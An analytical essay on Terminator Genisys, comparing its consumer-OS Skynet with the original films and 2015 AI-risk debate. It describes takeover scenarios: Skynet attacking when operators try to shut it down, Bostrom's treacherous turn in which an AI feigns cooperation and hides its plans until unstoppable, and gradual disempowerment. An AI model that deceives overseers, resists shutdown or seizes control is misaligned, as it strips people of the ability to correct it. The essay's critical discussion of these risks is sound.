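# Terminator Genisys (2015) and Skynet as a consumer operating system

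## The film and its new version of Skynet

*Terminator Genisys* is a 2015 American science fiction action film, the fifth in the series that James Cameron began with *The Terminator* in 1984. Alan Taylor directed it from a script by Laeta Kalogridis and Patrick Lussier, and Arnold Schwarzenegger returned as the Terminator. David Ellison's company Skydance Productions made it on a budget of about $155 million, and Paramount Pictures released it in the United States on 1 July 2015. The producers meant it as the first of three films, but neither sequel appeared. According to /Film's *40 Things We Learned On The Set Of 'Terminator'*, based on a July 2014 set visit, the filmmakers had worked out all three stories before shooting began and wanted to film the second and third in one nine-month stretch.

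The film restarts the story instead of continuing it. Lussier told The Washington Times (2015) that the writers began by going back to Cameron's first two films, and the third and fourth have no bearing on the plot. Barr, in *Terminator Genisys*, a fan study that goes through the Blu-ray almost minute by minute, finds evidence of this in the opening, where soldiers date the machines' attack to 1997, as in the second film, rather than 2004, as in the third. The new Skynet is therefore best compared with the Skynet of the 1984 and 1991 films.

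### The earlier Skynet

In *The Terminator* and *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), Skynet is an artificial intelligence that the company Cyberdyne Systems builds to run American defence. In the first film, Kyle Reese, a soldier who has travelled back from 2029, describes it as "hooked into everything, trusted to run it all". He says it came to see all humans as a threat, not only those on the other side, and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them.

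In the second film, Cyberdyne becomes the largest supplier of military computers, and its machines fly stealth bombers perfectly without crews. Congress passes a bill to fund Skynet, which goes online on 4 August 1997 and removes human decisions from strategic defence. It learns fast and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. Eastern time on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to switch it off. Skynet then fires nuclear missiles at Russia because it correctly expects the Russian counterstrike to destroy its enemies at home. Three billion people die, and the survivors call the date Judgment Day.

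The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on *Terminator Genisys* states that the original films give Skynet no motives. That seems a little too strong, because Reese's speech and the attempted shutdown give it a motive of self-preservation, though a thin one.

Cyberdyne's engineer Miles Dyson develops this Skynet from the damaged chip and arm of a Terminator, one of the human-looking killing machines that Skynet sends back through time. A hydraulic press crushed this Terminator in 1984. Skynet therefore owes its existence to a machine that it will later build, and the plot of *Genisys* is based on what happens if the remains of that machine are missing.

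### The altered timeline

The film opens in 2029, when the human resistance under John Connor is about to win. Skynet sends a T-800 Terminator to 1984 to kill Connor's mother, Sarah, before he is born. Kyle Reese volunteers to follow and protect her. As the time machine sends him back, he sees another soldier attack Connor. The soldier, credited as Alex, is Skynet in a humanlike body. During the trip, Reese gains memories of a childhood he never had, in which no bombs fell in 1997. These memories include a warning about something called Genisys and the year 2017.

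Reese arrives in a 1984 that differs from the one Connor described to him. Another Terminator killed Sarah's parents in 1973, and a reprogrammed T-800, whom she calls Pops, rescued and raised her. The film leaves open who sent Pops. Sarah already knows about Reese, Skynet and the war. She and Pops destroy the machines that come after them and use the newly arrived T-800's chip to finish their own time machine. Sarah wants to go to 1997 to stop Judgment Day, but Reese, relying on his new memories, persuades her to go to 2017 instead.

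With the T-800 gone, Cyberdyne has nothing to copy, so the Skynet of 1997 is never built. According to the *Genisys* page of the fan-maintained Terminator Wiki, Alex's attack fills Connor with microscopic machines and converts him into a Terminator loyal to Skynet. Alex then sends him to 2014, where he gives Cyberdyne the source code it lacks. When Sarah and Reese arrive in San Francisco in 2017, Connor comes to rescue them from the police. Pops, who has waited decades for them, shoots Connor and exposes what he has become.

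The three then race to Cyberdyne's headquarters and plant bombs there. Pops traps Connor in the magnetic field of a prototype time machine, and the blast sets off the bombs, destroying the building before Genisys can go online. A mid-credits scene shows that the system core has survived in an underground chamber. The synopsis in the Terminator Wiki's *Terminator Genisys (film)* adds that Skynet is now self-aware and looks on as a hologram. Barr instead lists the glowing sphere in the wreckage among the film's unanswered questions.

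### How the takeover would work

Genisys never launches, so the film contains only a plan for a takeover. It shows some of the plan on screen, describes some only in dialogue, and leaves out a surprising amount.

Miles Dyson, who dies in the second film, is alive in this timeline and funds the Genisys project. His son Danny runs its development and promotes it on a San Francisco talk show, about an hour into the film by Barr's timing. Cyberdyne now looks like a Silicon Valley firm, with a headquarters modelled on Oracle's. Sources describe its product differently. Phipps (2015), in *Terminator Genisys*, calls it an operating system that links everyone's information and devices. h2g2's *Terminator Genisys* describes it as an app for tablets and phones, and Suderman, in *Peter Suderman Reviews Terminator Genisys*, as a cross between a mobile operating system and a social network. The script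 adds to the confusion when a character praises Genisys as "the ultimate killer app", in the wording that both Phipps and GamesRadar+'s *Terminator Genisys review* give. (Truthdig's *Maybe It's Time to Terminate* has "a killer app".) An operating system suits the plot better because it would give Skynet far more control over a phone than an ordinary app could. It runs the device and controls what programs can do and which data they can reach, while an app normally has only the access that the operating system grants it.

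The largest gap in the story is how a consumer product becomes Skynet. The film shows Connor secretly linking himself to Genisys but does not explain what passes between them. The Terminator Wiki says only that Connor supplies "knowledge", possibly together with the will of Alex. If Connor transfers a finished hostile mind, then Genisys is a disguise for something that already exists. The hologram in the last act fits this reading, since it argues its case to Sarah and Reese before any launch has happened. If Connor supplies only code, Genisys might have to become hostile by itself once it is running, much as the first Skynet did. The warning that young Reese memorises, that one can "kill Skynet before it's born", fits this reading better.

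The film shows public demand before the launch through a few examples. In a line Suderman quotes, a character explains with approval that Genisys means "everything in my life is uploaded and online, 24-7". During the Dyson interview, a news ticker reports that Cyberdyne's stock is soaring. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction puts the number of people who have enrolled in advance at a billion, a scale the film can hardly show. Ellison's reason for making Skynet a consumer operating system, given in The Bearded Trio's *Production Notes for Terminator Genisys* (2015), was that Skynet "no longer has to break free". Sarah expresses doubt when she hears that people want to be connected all the time. She asks "Connected to what?" and, as Bright Lights Film Journal complains, gets no answer.

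The film mostly talks about linking devices rather than showing it as well. Truthdig quotes the promise that Genisys "connects your car to your phone to your television". Accounts differ on how much is already connected when Sarah and Reese arrive. According to the Terminator Wiki, Cyberdyne has already released Genisys for download and linked its users' phones, tablets and computers, with full activation still to come. The same site's synopsis of the film calls the system "soon-to-be-unveiled". Both can be right if people have installed software that is waiting for a signal, which would also explain the countdown, but viewers have to supply that explanation themselves. The best visible hint that something is already in place may be a hospital doctor's phone, which Barr noticed appears to read "Cynet" beside the signal strength.

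The film shows little of the military connection beyond the televised Dyson interview, which includes stock footage of the US Space Command centre and the Cheyenne Mountain complex, the bunker of the North American air defence command. Barr describes Genisys as joining public, private, corporate, industrial and military networks, and some of the public in the film worry about handing defence to it. Neither Barr nor the wiki's synopsis mentions a scene in which Genisys commands a weapon, or explains why the armed forces would join the same network as people's televisions. This is the weakest part of the plan as the film presents it, because Skynet would have no missiles without the military link.

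The film gives the countdown to Skynet's launch plenty of screen time. It stands at 13 hours when Connor reaches Cyberdyne just ahead of the heroes and cuts it to 15 minutes. TheShiznit's *Terminator Genisys* asks why a Skynet that is already in every American home cannot bring its own launch forward. Skynet eventually does so, which strengthens the complaint, because Connor could presumably have done it a day earlier and met no resistance. The hologram provides a partial excuse. It appears first as a boy of about ten, then as a teenager, then as an adult, which suggests that the program is still maturing and not ready for release.

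The deadline matters because, until the launch, Genisys sits on machines in one building, where bombs can destroy it. Barr's collection of dialogue clips includes the warning that "once it's uploaded from the servers, then it can't be stopped". TV Tropes similarly describes a master computer at Cyberdyne trying to spread itself across the globe. The hologram makes the same threat, though sources quote it slightly differently. The Terminator Wiki has "In exactly 4 minutes... I will be everywhere", which ties the speech to the deadline, while Bright Lights Film Journal has "Soon, I will be everywhere".

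This also suggests why Skynet wants consumers, which the film doesn't explain. If the military networks supply the missiles, a billion phones add little to the attack, but they could help Skynet survive. The operators of the first Skynet tried to shut it down, and nobody can shut down a program that runs everywhere.

The film never shows Skynet's 2017 attack. Its opening minutes show the Judgment Day of 1997, with missiles passing an airliner's window and a nuclear blast levelling San Francisco. The 2017 attack is mentioned only in young Reese's warning, "When Genisys comes online, Judgement Day begins", and the audience has to imagine it from the earlier images. Skynet's aim is also uncertain. TV Tropes says the new Skynet plans to kill everyone once it is online, while the Terminator Wiki says it believes that humans tend to destroy themselves and would be better off under the rule of machines.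 The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction finds the scheme absurd, on the grounds that genocide is a poor way to enslave a billion users for profit. But the profit motive is Cyberdyne's, and nothing in the hologram's speeches suggests that Skynet shares it. The objection still has some merit, because the film raises a modern worry about what technology firms do with their customers but ends with a villain from the 1984 film.

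The launch date is also unclear. Reese's new memories put it in October 2017, while the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction gives May. The traffic camera that records Sarah and Reese's arrival, about a day before the launch, shows 28 August 2017, 11:40 p.m. That is twenty minutes before the twentieth anniversary of the original Judgment Day, so the date may be a leftover from another draft or a joke by the art department. October is the better date to use because it is the one in the dialogue.

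### The two Skynets compared

The main novelty of *Genisys* is that members of the public do much of the work of connecting Skynet themselves. Earlier films had already shown Skynet as a networked system. In *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), it spreads over the internet disguised as a virus and turns out to have no central core to blow up. Barr also notes the resemblance to *Genisys*. Reese had described Skynet as "hooked into everything" from the start of the series.

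| | Skynet in the 1984 and 1991 films | Genisys in the 2015 film |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | Cyberdyne Systems, for the US military, using parts of a Terminator from the future | Cyberdyne Systems under the Dysons, using source code from the converted John Connor |
| Purpose | To run strategic defence without human decisions | To link users' devices, and civilian and military networks, in one system |
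| Route to power | Congress funds it and the military gives it control of weapons | The public signs up in advance; at launch it would spread from Cyberdyne's servers to everything on the network |
| Motive | Survival: it sees all humans as a threat, and its operators try to switch it off | Mixed: it insists on its right to exist, boasts of evolving faster than humans and holds that they destroy themselves |
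| Judgment Day | 29 August 1997 | October 2017 in the dialogue; the heroes prevent it, but the core survives |

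## The claim that people would invite Skynet in

### What the makers said

In Den of Geek's *David Ellison & Dana Goldberg interview*, conducted on the set in July 2014, the two producers had to justify making another *Terminator* film. Ellison said the team had constantly asked itself "Why now?" He answered that Cameron's films were Cold War allegories and that people's relationship with technology had changed since. "Skynet no longer has to beat down your front door," he said, because people invite it into their lives at the Apple Store. He mentioned the thumbprint scanners and microphones in phones, and said people were addicted to their technology.

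Ellison gave a fuller version around the film's Berlin premiere in 2015, in SlashFilm's *Skydance Heads David Ellison And Dana Goldberg Talk Future Of Terminator*. He recalled that in the early 1990s people were pushing back against the internet, and Hollywood was making films like *Hackers* and *The Net* (both actually released in 1995) in which connected devices were evil. By 2015, he said, people queued for the latest phone or watch. He credited the novelist Kurt Vonnegut with the idea of "sleepwalking into a slave society", and was probably thinking of *Player Piano* (1952), in which machines do most of the work and most people have nothing useful left to do. Ellison had close ties to the technology industry himself. His father co-founded Oracle, and Ellison told SlashFilm that Apple's Steve Jobs had been like an uncle to him.

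The filmmakers also kept bringing up the singularity. The word usually means a future point at which AI overtakes human intelligence and improves itself so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. Some people use it instead for the merging of humans and machines, and Kastrenakes gives both meanings in *On set with Arnold*, a set report for The Verge. Ellison leaned towards the merger. In Gizmodo's *I Stared Into The Red Eye Of The T-800* his example is eye implants, and /Film came away from its own set visit with the idea that wearable devices would lead to bionic ones. But either kind of singularity could happen without the other, since people can depend on implants that contain no AI and a superintelligent AI could do without implants. In the film the merger happens to John Connor, whom Ellison called the personification of the theme. Connor bonds with a machine more completely than any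 other character, but he does so because Alex attacked him, not because he invited it in.

Goldberg told Kastrenakes that *The Terminator* was a cautionary tale about how much trust people put in machines, and that restaurants were now full of people texting instead of speaking to each other. "It sort of has Skynet written all over it," she said. It's an odd example of trust, because the diners are distracted by their phones rather than letting them decide anything. A driver who follows a navigation app down a closed road would have been a better one.

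Alan Taylor had a darker view than Ellison. In SlashFilm's *Director Alan Taylor*, he said that most people no longer lay awake worrying about nuclear war, but were unnerved by the way technology was coming into their lives. He also said that people naturally chase freedom and then hand it over as fast as they can, because it terrifies them. Ellison's sleepwalkers don't know what they are giving up, so a warning might wake them, while the people Taylor describes know and are relieved. The finished film mostly follows Ellison. Its Genisys customers are cheerful about being online all day, and none seems to be running away from freedom.

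### Testing the claim

None of the makers set this out as a formal argument. To get from a queue outside a shop to the end of the world, it seems to need four premises:

1. People adopt convenient technology without scrutiny.
2. One system on every device gains access to people's data and machines.
3. That access gives the system control.
4. An AI with that control would use it against the people who let it in.

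Ellison's evidence for careless adoption, the queues for phones, is thin. People who queue for a phone want it, but they may have read every review and decided that the benefits are worth some loss of privacy. Institutions can also refuse to adopt a product. Chen (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Gets File and App Control in Windows*, mentions that the US House of Representatives banned its staff from using Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, over data security concerns. In support of Ellison, Pandey (2026), in *Apple wants to stop you from blindly trusting AI agents*, reports that Apple planned stricter controls on Full Disk Access, the Mac setting that opens nearly all of a user's files to a program. Apple would have little reason to do this if it expected users to be careful.

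Social and commercial pressure explains mass adoption better than carelessness does. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people could lose control to AI without any attack, argues that once much of social and cultural life runs through AI systems, network effects put people who stay out at a disadvantage. It also predicts that firms that keep strict human oversight will lose business to firms that don't. A person could therefore distrust a system and install it anyway. The film could use this explanation without losing anything, and its billion customers would seem less foolish.

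Genisys could gain access to everything more easily as an operating system than as an app. If someone installs a flashlight app that asks for their location and contacts, they can refuse. The operating system then withholds both, and the app can't get them without exploiting a security flaw. No software above the operating system controls its access in the same way. It handles the location data before any app can ask for it, displays the permission request and stores the answer, so a user's permissions do very little to restrict it.

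An operating system still can't read a file encrypted elsewhere with a key the device has never held, log in to a bank account whose details nobody has entered or stored on the device, or reach a computer that has no connection to it. But the premise is close to true for the devices it runs, provided Genisys is an operating system. If it is an iPhone app, as some descriptions of the film suggest, Apple's permissions apply to it. Apple doesn't let iPhone owners replace the operating system, and the film never explains how Cyberdyne got round this.

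AI agents, programs that carry out tasks as well as answer questions, now have considerable access to consumer computers. Since December 2025, Windows 11 has required a user's consent before each agent can open personal files, according to *Windows 11 AI Consent Now Required for Agent File Access* (Mills, 2026). The consent covers six folders together, so a user can't grant access to only one. *A guide to agentic AI* (Hughes, 2026) describes the wider plans for agents in Windows that Microsoft presented at its 2026 Build conference. In October Copilot gained access to files and the ability to act across the whole system on some PCs, but Chen reports that separate software enforces the limits and that an agent can't change its own permissions. In November Google let paying subscribers use its Gemini assistant to operate Mac applications, local files and browsers, according to *AI Autonomy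 Test as Gemini Gains Mac Control* (Cross, 2026). Gemini can also phone businesses and pay through Google Pay for users in the United States, according to *Google Gemini Can Now Call Businesses and Complete Purchases on Users' Behalf* (Giret, 2026). Apple has been tightening access at the same time. *macOS 27.3 gives users more say over what AI agents can access* (Pandey, 2026) describes app-by-app permissions and stronger warnings before a user grants Full Disk Access. Apple's own autonomous assistant was still at an early stage in November, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Apple Will Charge Rent to Every Agent* (Feeley, 2026).

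So people have let AI into their computers, much as Ellison described, and some also let it handle money. These agents run under an operating system that can block their actions. Genisys would have no such check, because it would be the operating system itself.

Ellison argues as if access and control were the same thing. Apple apparently separates them, since Cross reports that a November test version of macOS split a permission called "Device Control and Data Access" into two. A program with access to someone's email can collect a great deal of information about them, but it also needs control to send a message in their name. An operating system has both. With a billion phones, Skynet could listen to people, impersonate them, spend their money and cut them off from each other, which would be a catastrophe even without a war.

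Skynet couldn't fire a missile from a phone. It gets its weapons in the film because the military decides to join the network, and consumers have no part in that decision. Here *Genisys* falls back on the plot of *Terminator 2* (1991), in which a government gives Skynet the weapons. The nuclear attack also makes less sense the more Skynet relies on consumer devices, because a nuclear war would destroy many of the power stations, data centres and phone masts it would need.

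Nothing in the producers' interviews supports the remaining part of the claim, that Skynet would be hostile. Phone owners' willingness to carry Apple's microphones for years is not evidence that an AI in Apple's position would turn against them. The screenwriters explain the hostility through the time-travel plot, in which Skynet was already an enemy before anyone in this timeline downloaded it, and not through consumer technology. In Den of Geek's *Terminator Genisys Writers*, Laeta Kalogridis explains that the film's Skynet comes from another universe, which is why it says it has come a long way.

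### Kill Screen's objections

Kill Screen, a magazine about video games and culture, objected to this. Its essay argues that *Genisys* discards Skynet's real origin, "a well-intentioned accident". People built the first Skynet to prevent war, and it lashed out at them in fear when it woke up. The essay compares it to Ultron, the peacekeeping AI that Tony Stark creates in the Marvel films, and to Isaac Asimov's stories, in which machines ordered to protect people conclude that they need sweeping powers to do it. Genisys, the essay argues, is instead the work of people who want to harm humanity. The essay admits that this may be "a little harsh", and it is unfair to the Dysons, who mean no harm, though Connor and Alex do.

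The writers could reply that the accident still happened. Kalogridis insists that the earlier timelines "still exist", so the invading Skynet may have begun as somebody's honest mistake in one of them. This solves the plot problem, although she concedes that the finished film doesn't spell it out. It helps the theme much less. Ellison wanted the film to reflect the present, when a technology company could have such an accident but couldn't be sabotaged by a visitor from another universe. The sabotage also excuses the company and its customers from blame.

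Kill Screen also complains that the audience never sees the new Judgment Day. It isn't very convincing to answer that the heroes prevent the attack and that the makers were saving material for two sequels. The heroes of *Terminator 2* also set out to prevent an attack, and Cameron showed it anyway, in Sarah's nightmare of a playground burning. The essay offers a more interesting defence, which is that Skynet might not need to launch anything because it can win by waiting for people to shed their humanity and integrate with their machines. Had the film taken that approach, it would have been much closer to Ellison's stated idea.

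The essayist argues most broadly that *Genisys* expresses an older generation's fear. In the essayist's view, baby boomers used to fear nuclear war, and when the Cold War ended they found "a new irrational fear: technology". In the film, people from the 1980s travel through time with a 1980s action star and blow up a thinly disguised Google. The essayist is too young to remember the 1980s, can't convert Fahrenheit to Celsius, and sees no problem with asking a watch to do it.

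This is only partly right about the makers. Ellison told SlashFilm that he was eight when he saw *Terminator 2*, so he was in his early thirties when *Genisys* came out. A fear can also belong to one generation and still be justified. Kill Screen calls this one irrational with little argument, and the watch is arguably a counterexample. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop investing in skills that machines are about to take over, which then makes the machines harder to do without.

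Two smaller complaints in the essay are harder to answer. One is that Connor, whose body is full of tiny machines, could have represented wearable technology that ends up consuming its wearer, but the film favors explosions over developing the idea. The other is that the heroes destroy the main servers of a company with billions of customers, and the film doesn't spend even "a single second" on what that would do to the world. If people have uploaded their whole lives to Genisys, bombing it would hurt them badly. The makers present the public as helplessly dependent on the system but still want its destruction to be a happy ending.

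### The treacherous turn and gradual disempowerment

Two arguments about real AI resemble the film's premise. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a hypothetical world in which driverless trucks crash and military drones fire at innocent people. Engineers make the systems smarter, accidents become less common, and everyone learns that smarter AI is safer. A research group then tests a more general AI in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment. Its behaviour becomes more reassuring as its intelligence grows, so the researchers let it out.

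Bostrom calls the next step the treacherous turn. While an AI is weak it cooperates, and it cooperates better as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning or provocation and starts reshaping the world to suit its own goals. It may or may not have planned this from the start. In one of his examples, an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy gives helpful answers and earns money, until it becomes clever enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. If it can't yet get away with this, it hides the idea until nobody can stop it.

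*Genisys* has the same outline, with a helpful product that turns on its users as soon as they can no longer shut it down. But Genisys hasn't launched, so its customers trust it because of advertising rather than good behavior. Its hologram also tells Sarah and Reese what it is about to do while their bombs can still destroy it, a mistake that Bostrom's AI avoids. Bostrom's AI fools careful people, passing their lengthy tests. If Bostrom is right, careful shoppers would be in nearly as much danger as careless ones, which makes Ellison's point about carelessness irrelevant. The treacherous turn explains how hostility could stay hidden behind good service, which the producers' case does not, but it doesn't establish that an AI would have harmful goals in the first place.

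Gradual disempowerment is closer to what Ellison said in his interviews. Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well, for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. In the United States, workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of the economy, so firms have to respond to what ordinary people want.

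If AI does the work instead of people, wages shrink, and people's influence as consumers shrinks with them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, much as some oil states can ignore theirs. Each loss makes the others worse, because companies can spend their growing wealth on influencing law and public opinion. In the end people can no longer control resources or affect what happens to them, and may not be able to feed themselves. No AI has to plan this, because each system can do what its owner asked while society as a whole gradually stops serving human interests.

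This fits the sleepwalking, Vonnegut's novel and the first half of the film's premise, in which people and institutions take up Genisys because it is useful. It does not fit the film's sudden attack. *Genisys* has a villain with a face, a countdown and a building that the heroes can blow up. Gradual disempowerment has none of these, and bombing a data centre wouldn't give people back their jobs or their votes. Such a future would be more like the morning after that Kill Screen wanted the film to explore.

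However, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot conversations, distinguishes using an AI assistant from being disempowered, and notes that deferring to an assistant isn't necessarily a problem. It suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI agents working alone. The trouble would start if such teams won because they were more efficient, but their work no longer reflected human values.

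Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would let things go so far. Jedlička objects that the scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues, like others of its kind, includes only feedbacks that make matters worse. Society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas real societies argue, organise and fight over new technology. Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this objection by arguing that the same economic pressure that replaces workers also weakens the governments and movements that might resist.

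The objection is more damaging to the film. In Ellison's account, people let Skynet in because it is a convenient product, but convenient products can still provoke boycotts, lawsuits and bans. Some characters in *Genisys* voice concern about handing over national defence, but the only organised resistance comes from Sarah, Reese and an ageing Terminator carrying explosives.

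## The film and the AI-risk news of 2015

Ellison answered "Why now?" by pointing to phones and the Apple Store, but he could also have pointed to news about AI. In the seven months before *Genisys* opened, several famous scientists and businessmen warned publicly that advanced AI might do enormous harm, and reporters often used Skynet to explain the warnings.

### From Hawking's warning to the weapons letter

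The physicist Stephen Hawking, who had motor neurone disease and spoke through a computer, gave the best-known warning on 2 December 2014. An interviewer asked about his new software, which learned to suggest his next word. In the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, Hawking calls such simple AI useful but says full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He expected it to redesign itself faster and faster, and thought that people, limited by slow biological evolution, couldn't keep up. A report by the news agency AFP, which Space Daily ran as *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014), compared his scenario to the *Terminator* films, although he had mentioned no robots or missiles.

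A trailer for *Genisys* came out the same week. Vice's *We Asked a Robotics Expert to Break Down the ‘Terminator’* opens by saying the trailer could hardly have come at a better time.

On 11 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, announced an open letter. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) described it as a call for research on making AI robust and beneficial as well as more capable. The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), is mild. It raises the hope of ending disease and poverty, and refers to the dangers only as "potential pitfalls". Hawking and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, signed it, as did many people who were building AI, including the founders of DeepMind and the head of Facebook's AI laboratory.

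Newspapers made the letter sound more alarming. *Debate over artificial intelligence raises moral, legal and technical questions*, Lo's South China Morning Post article from that month, began with Skynet's nuclear war and Reese's speech about extermination before discussing the letter. Lo did notice that the debate focused on the more sensational passages, some from a position paper attached to the letter.

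Musk then pledged $10 million to the Institute for research, as Siegel (2015) reported on 15 January in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*. Musk explained that leading researchers considered AI safety important and that he agreed with them. Engadget wrote in the headline on its *Future of Life Institute* topic page that he wanted to keep AI "from going full Skynet".

The Institute announced its first grants on the day the film was released. Vanian (2015), in *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer*, reported on 1 July that 37 research groups would share about $7 million.

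Four weeks later, on 28 July, AI and robotics researchers released a second letter through the Future of Life Institute, asking for a ban on offensive weapons that choose and attack targets without meaningful human control. The *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) gives the example of armed quadcopters that hunt for people who fit a description. The signatories thought such weapons were years away, not decades, and would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" because they would be cheap and need no rare materials.

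This letter got far more attention than a research agenda normally would. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Media Coverage on Killer Robots* (2015) lists 1,821 articles in some forty languages, 594 of them in English. The number overstates the amount of independent reporting, since many outlets ran versions of the same AP or AFP story. Judging by their headlines, some entries are only about Hawking's plan to answer questions on Reddit. BuzzFeed's headline was that Musk and Hawking wanted "To Save Us From The Terminators". By then *Genisys* had been in American cinemas for almost a month, so the letter can't have helped its opening.

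### The partnership article

The film's marketing directly used the earlier news. On 9 June 2015, The Huffington Post (now HuffPost) published an article that it described as a partnership with *Terminator Genisys*. The article gives five reasons to take AI seriously as a threat, followed by a plot summary and the release date.

The first reason is military and covers drones, robots that might decide to kill without a human order, and MonsterMind, a US National Security Agency cyber weapon that could supposedly intercept all American digital communication and strike back by itself. The article's comment is, "If that isn't Skynet in its real-life form, what is?" The second and third reasons are that computers are getting faster and that they are getting smarter. The fourth is that robots are starting to look human, such as Geminoid F, a Japanese android with 65 facial expressions.

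Parts of the HuffPost article are careless. It predicts that a computer could match the human brain's processing power by 2025, but a paragraph later reports that China's Tianhe-2 supercomputer has already passed it. It gives Tianhe-2's speed as 34^16 calculations per second, which is about a hundred million times too high; the writer presumably meant 34 × 10^15. It also calls telling a dog from a cat "incredibly hard" for a computer, although the open letter it later cites lists image classification among AI's recent successes.

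That letter appears under the fifth reason, "An Elite Opposition Is Forming", together with Hawking's warning and Musk's $10 million. The letter never mentions an existential threat, although HuffPost says the signatories want to make sure AI doesn't pose one. "Opposition" is also an odd word for a group that included the heads of several leading AI laboratories, all asking for more research in their own field.

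Oddly for a promotion of this film, the article never mentions an operating system. It introduces Skynet as a "Global Digital Defense Network", as in the Cold War films, and puts the machines' future a little more than a decade away, although Judgment Day in *Genisys* was only two years off. Ellison had been talking to journalists about phones, but his film's advertising went back to drones and androids. Live Science's *How Real-Life AI Rivals 'Terminator'*, a 2015 article with no announced connection to the studio, likewise uses *Genisys* to introduce a discussion of military drones. The older Skynet was probably easier to connect to the news, because the armed forces were developing such weapons, while nobody was selling an operating system like Genisys.

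### Tegmark's objection

The Future of Life Institute also mentions the film in its grant announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*. The announcement notes that *Genisys* is opening that week and says the organisers want to separate fact from fiction. The Institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, says he doesn't expect the Terminator scenario to come true and complains that it "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI".

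The list of grants gives a good idea of these issues, which Tegmark doesn't spell out. The Institute chose the 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants. Three projects were to develop AI systems that learn what people want by observing human behaviour. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University would work on systems that explain their decisions, and Peter Asaro would study who is liable when an autonomous machine breaks the law. The largest award, $1.5 million, went to Nick Bostrom for a research centre on AI policy. Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would study how to keep a superintelligent system's interests in line with human values.

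The argument behind Tegmark's sentence is fuller in the Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, a later page. It blames the usual press story, with its picture of an armed robot, for up to three mistakes:

- **Consciousness.** A driverless car that hits someone does the same damage whether or not it feels anything. What matters is what an AI does.
- **Evil.** People who build a dam don't hate the ants whose hill they flood. A very capable AI could harm people in the same way while pursuing some goal that had nothing to do with them.
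- **Robots.** A superintelligent AI could make money, invent weapons and manipulate leaders through "merely an internet connection", and could pay people to do any physical work.

This is a good account of what the Institute was worried about, but it doesn't establish that the films distract anyone. For that, attention to Skynet would have to take attention away from the research. The events of 2015 are at least as easy to read the other way, since the Institute put the film's name in its own press release and the news report reproduced as the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* repeated Tegmark's remark about it. (The headline kept the evil anyway.)

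Denying the resemblance can also mislead readers. Vanian wrote in Fortune that the disasters in question were not Hollywood's but "more practical in nature", and gave the example of who gets the ticket if a robot runs a red light. That describes Asaro's project fairly but leaves out Fallenstein's, so a reader could easily conclude that Musk had given $10 million only for legal questions like this one.

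The charge of distraction can also be made against the Institute. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* argues that the whole idea of machines replacing humanity draws attention from duller and likelier near-term risks. On that view, Fallenstein's grant is part of the distraction.

### The reply

The most direct answer to this way of talking is skluug (2022), *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk. The pseudonymous writer admits to having no relevant expertise and reduces the case for concern to two claims: people may one day build AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. *The Terminator* has the same premise, so skluug argues that advocates who deny any likeness are undermining the one thing their audience already understands.

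The central part of the post argues that Skynet doesn't hate anyone in the first two films, citing Reese's speech and the attempted shutdown. Advocates often object that the films show machines that hate people, whereas the real worry is instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to protect itself and remove obstacles, since it can't reach the goal if someone switches it off. skluug's reading seems right, so the second of the Institute's three mistakes doesn't apply to the original Skynet, though it still applies to the press coverage.

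In the post, skluug concedes other differences. The time travel is absurd, though people who ask whether AI risk is like *Terminator* aren't asking about that. The war is also too even, because a superintelligence would leave the resistance almost no chance. In that respect, skluug writes, the real risk would be "worse than Terminator". He or she also accuses advocates of motivated reasoning, saying that they call their concern different because people find the film silly, and then describe something that sounds just like it. One example is a Vox article that contrasted *Terminator* with researcher Paul Christiano's scenario in which AI systems seek influence. The article treated influence as persuasion, but Christiano replied that he had meant control of resources in general, with control of the military as a central example.

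Matthew Yglesias, whose podcast interview had prompted the post, took up its case in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*. He also identified its main difficulty, which is that most people saw the films long ago or know only a few clips, and remember Arnold Schwarzenegger as a time-travelling android who gets into fights. A comparison that is faithful to the script can therefore still give people the wrong impression. Because skluug's evidence is mostly about the script, it doesn't directly address Tegmark's worry, which is about that impression.

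### Whether the objection reaches Genisys

Tegmark referred to "the Terminator scenario" in general and did not discuss the new film's plot. Judged against the Institute's three mistakes, *Genisys* does better than its predecessors on robots and worse on evil. Its Skynet would spread as software to a billion phones, which goes well beyond "merely an internet connection". The operating system is therefore the part of the film that Tegmark's side had least reason to reject. But this Skynet is hostile before anyone installs it, so skluug's defence of its motive in the 1984 film does not fit well here. The film also surrounds the software with robots and ends with a plan for nuclear war. Viewers would have made the mistake Tegmark had in mind if they left worried about killer androids rather than software updates.

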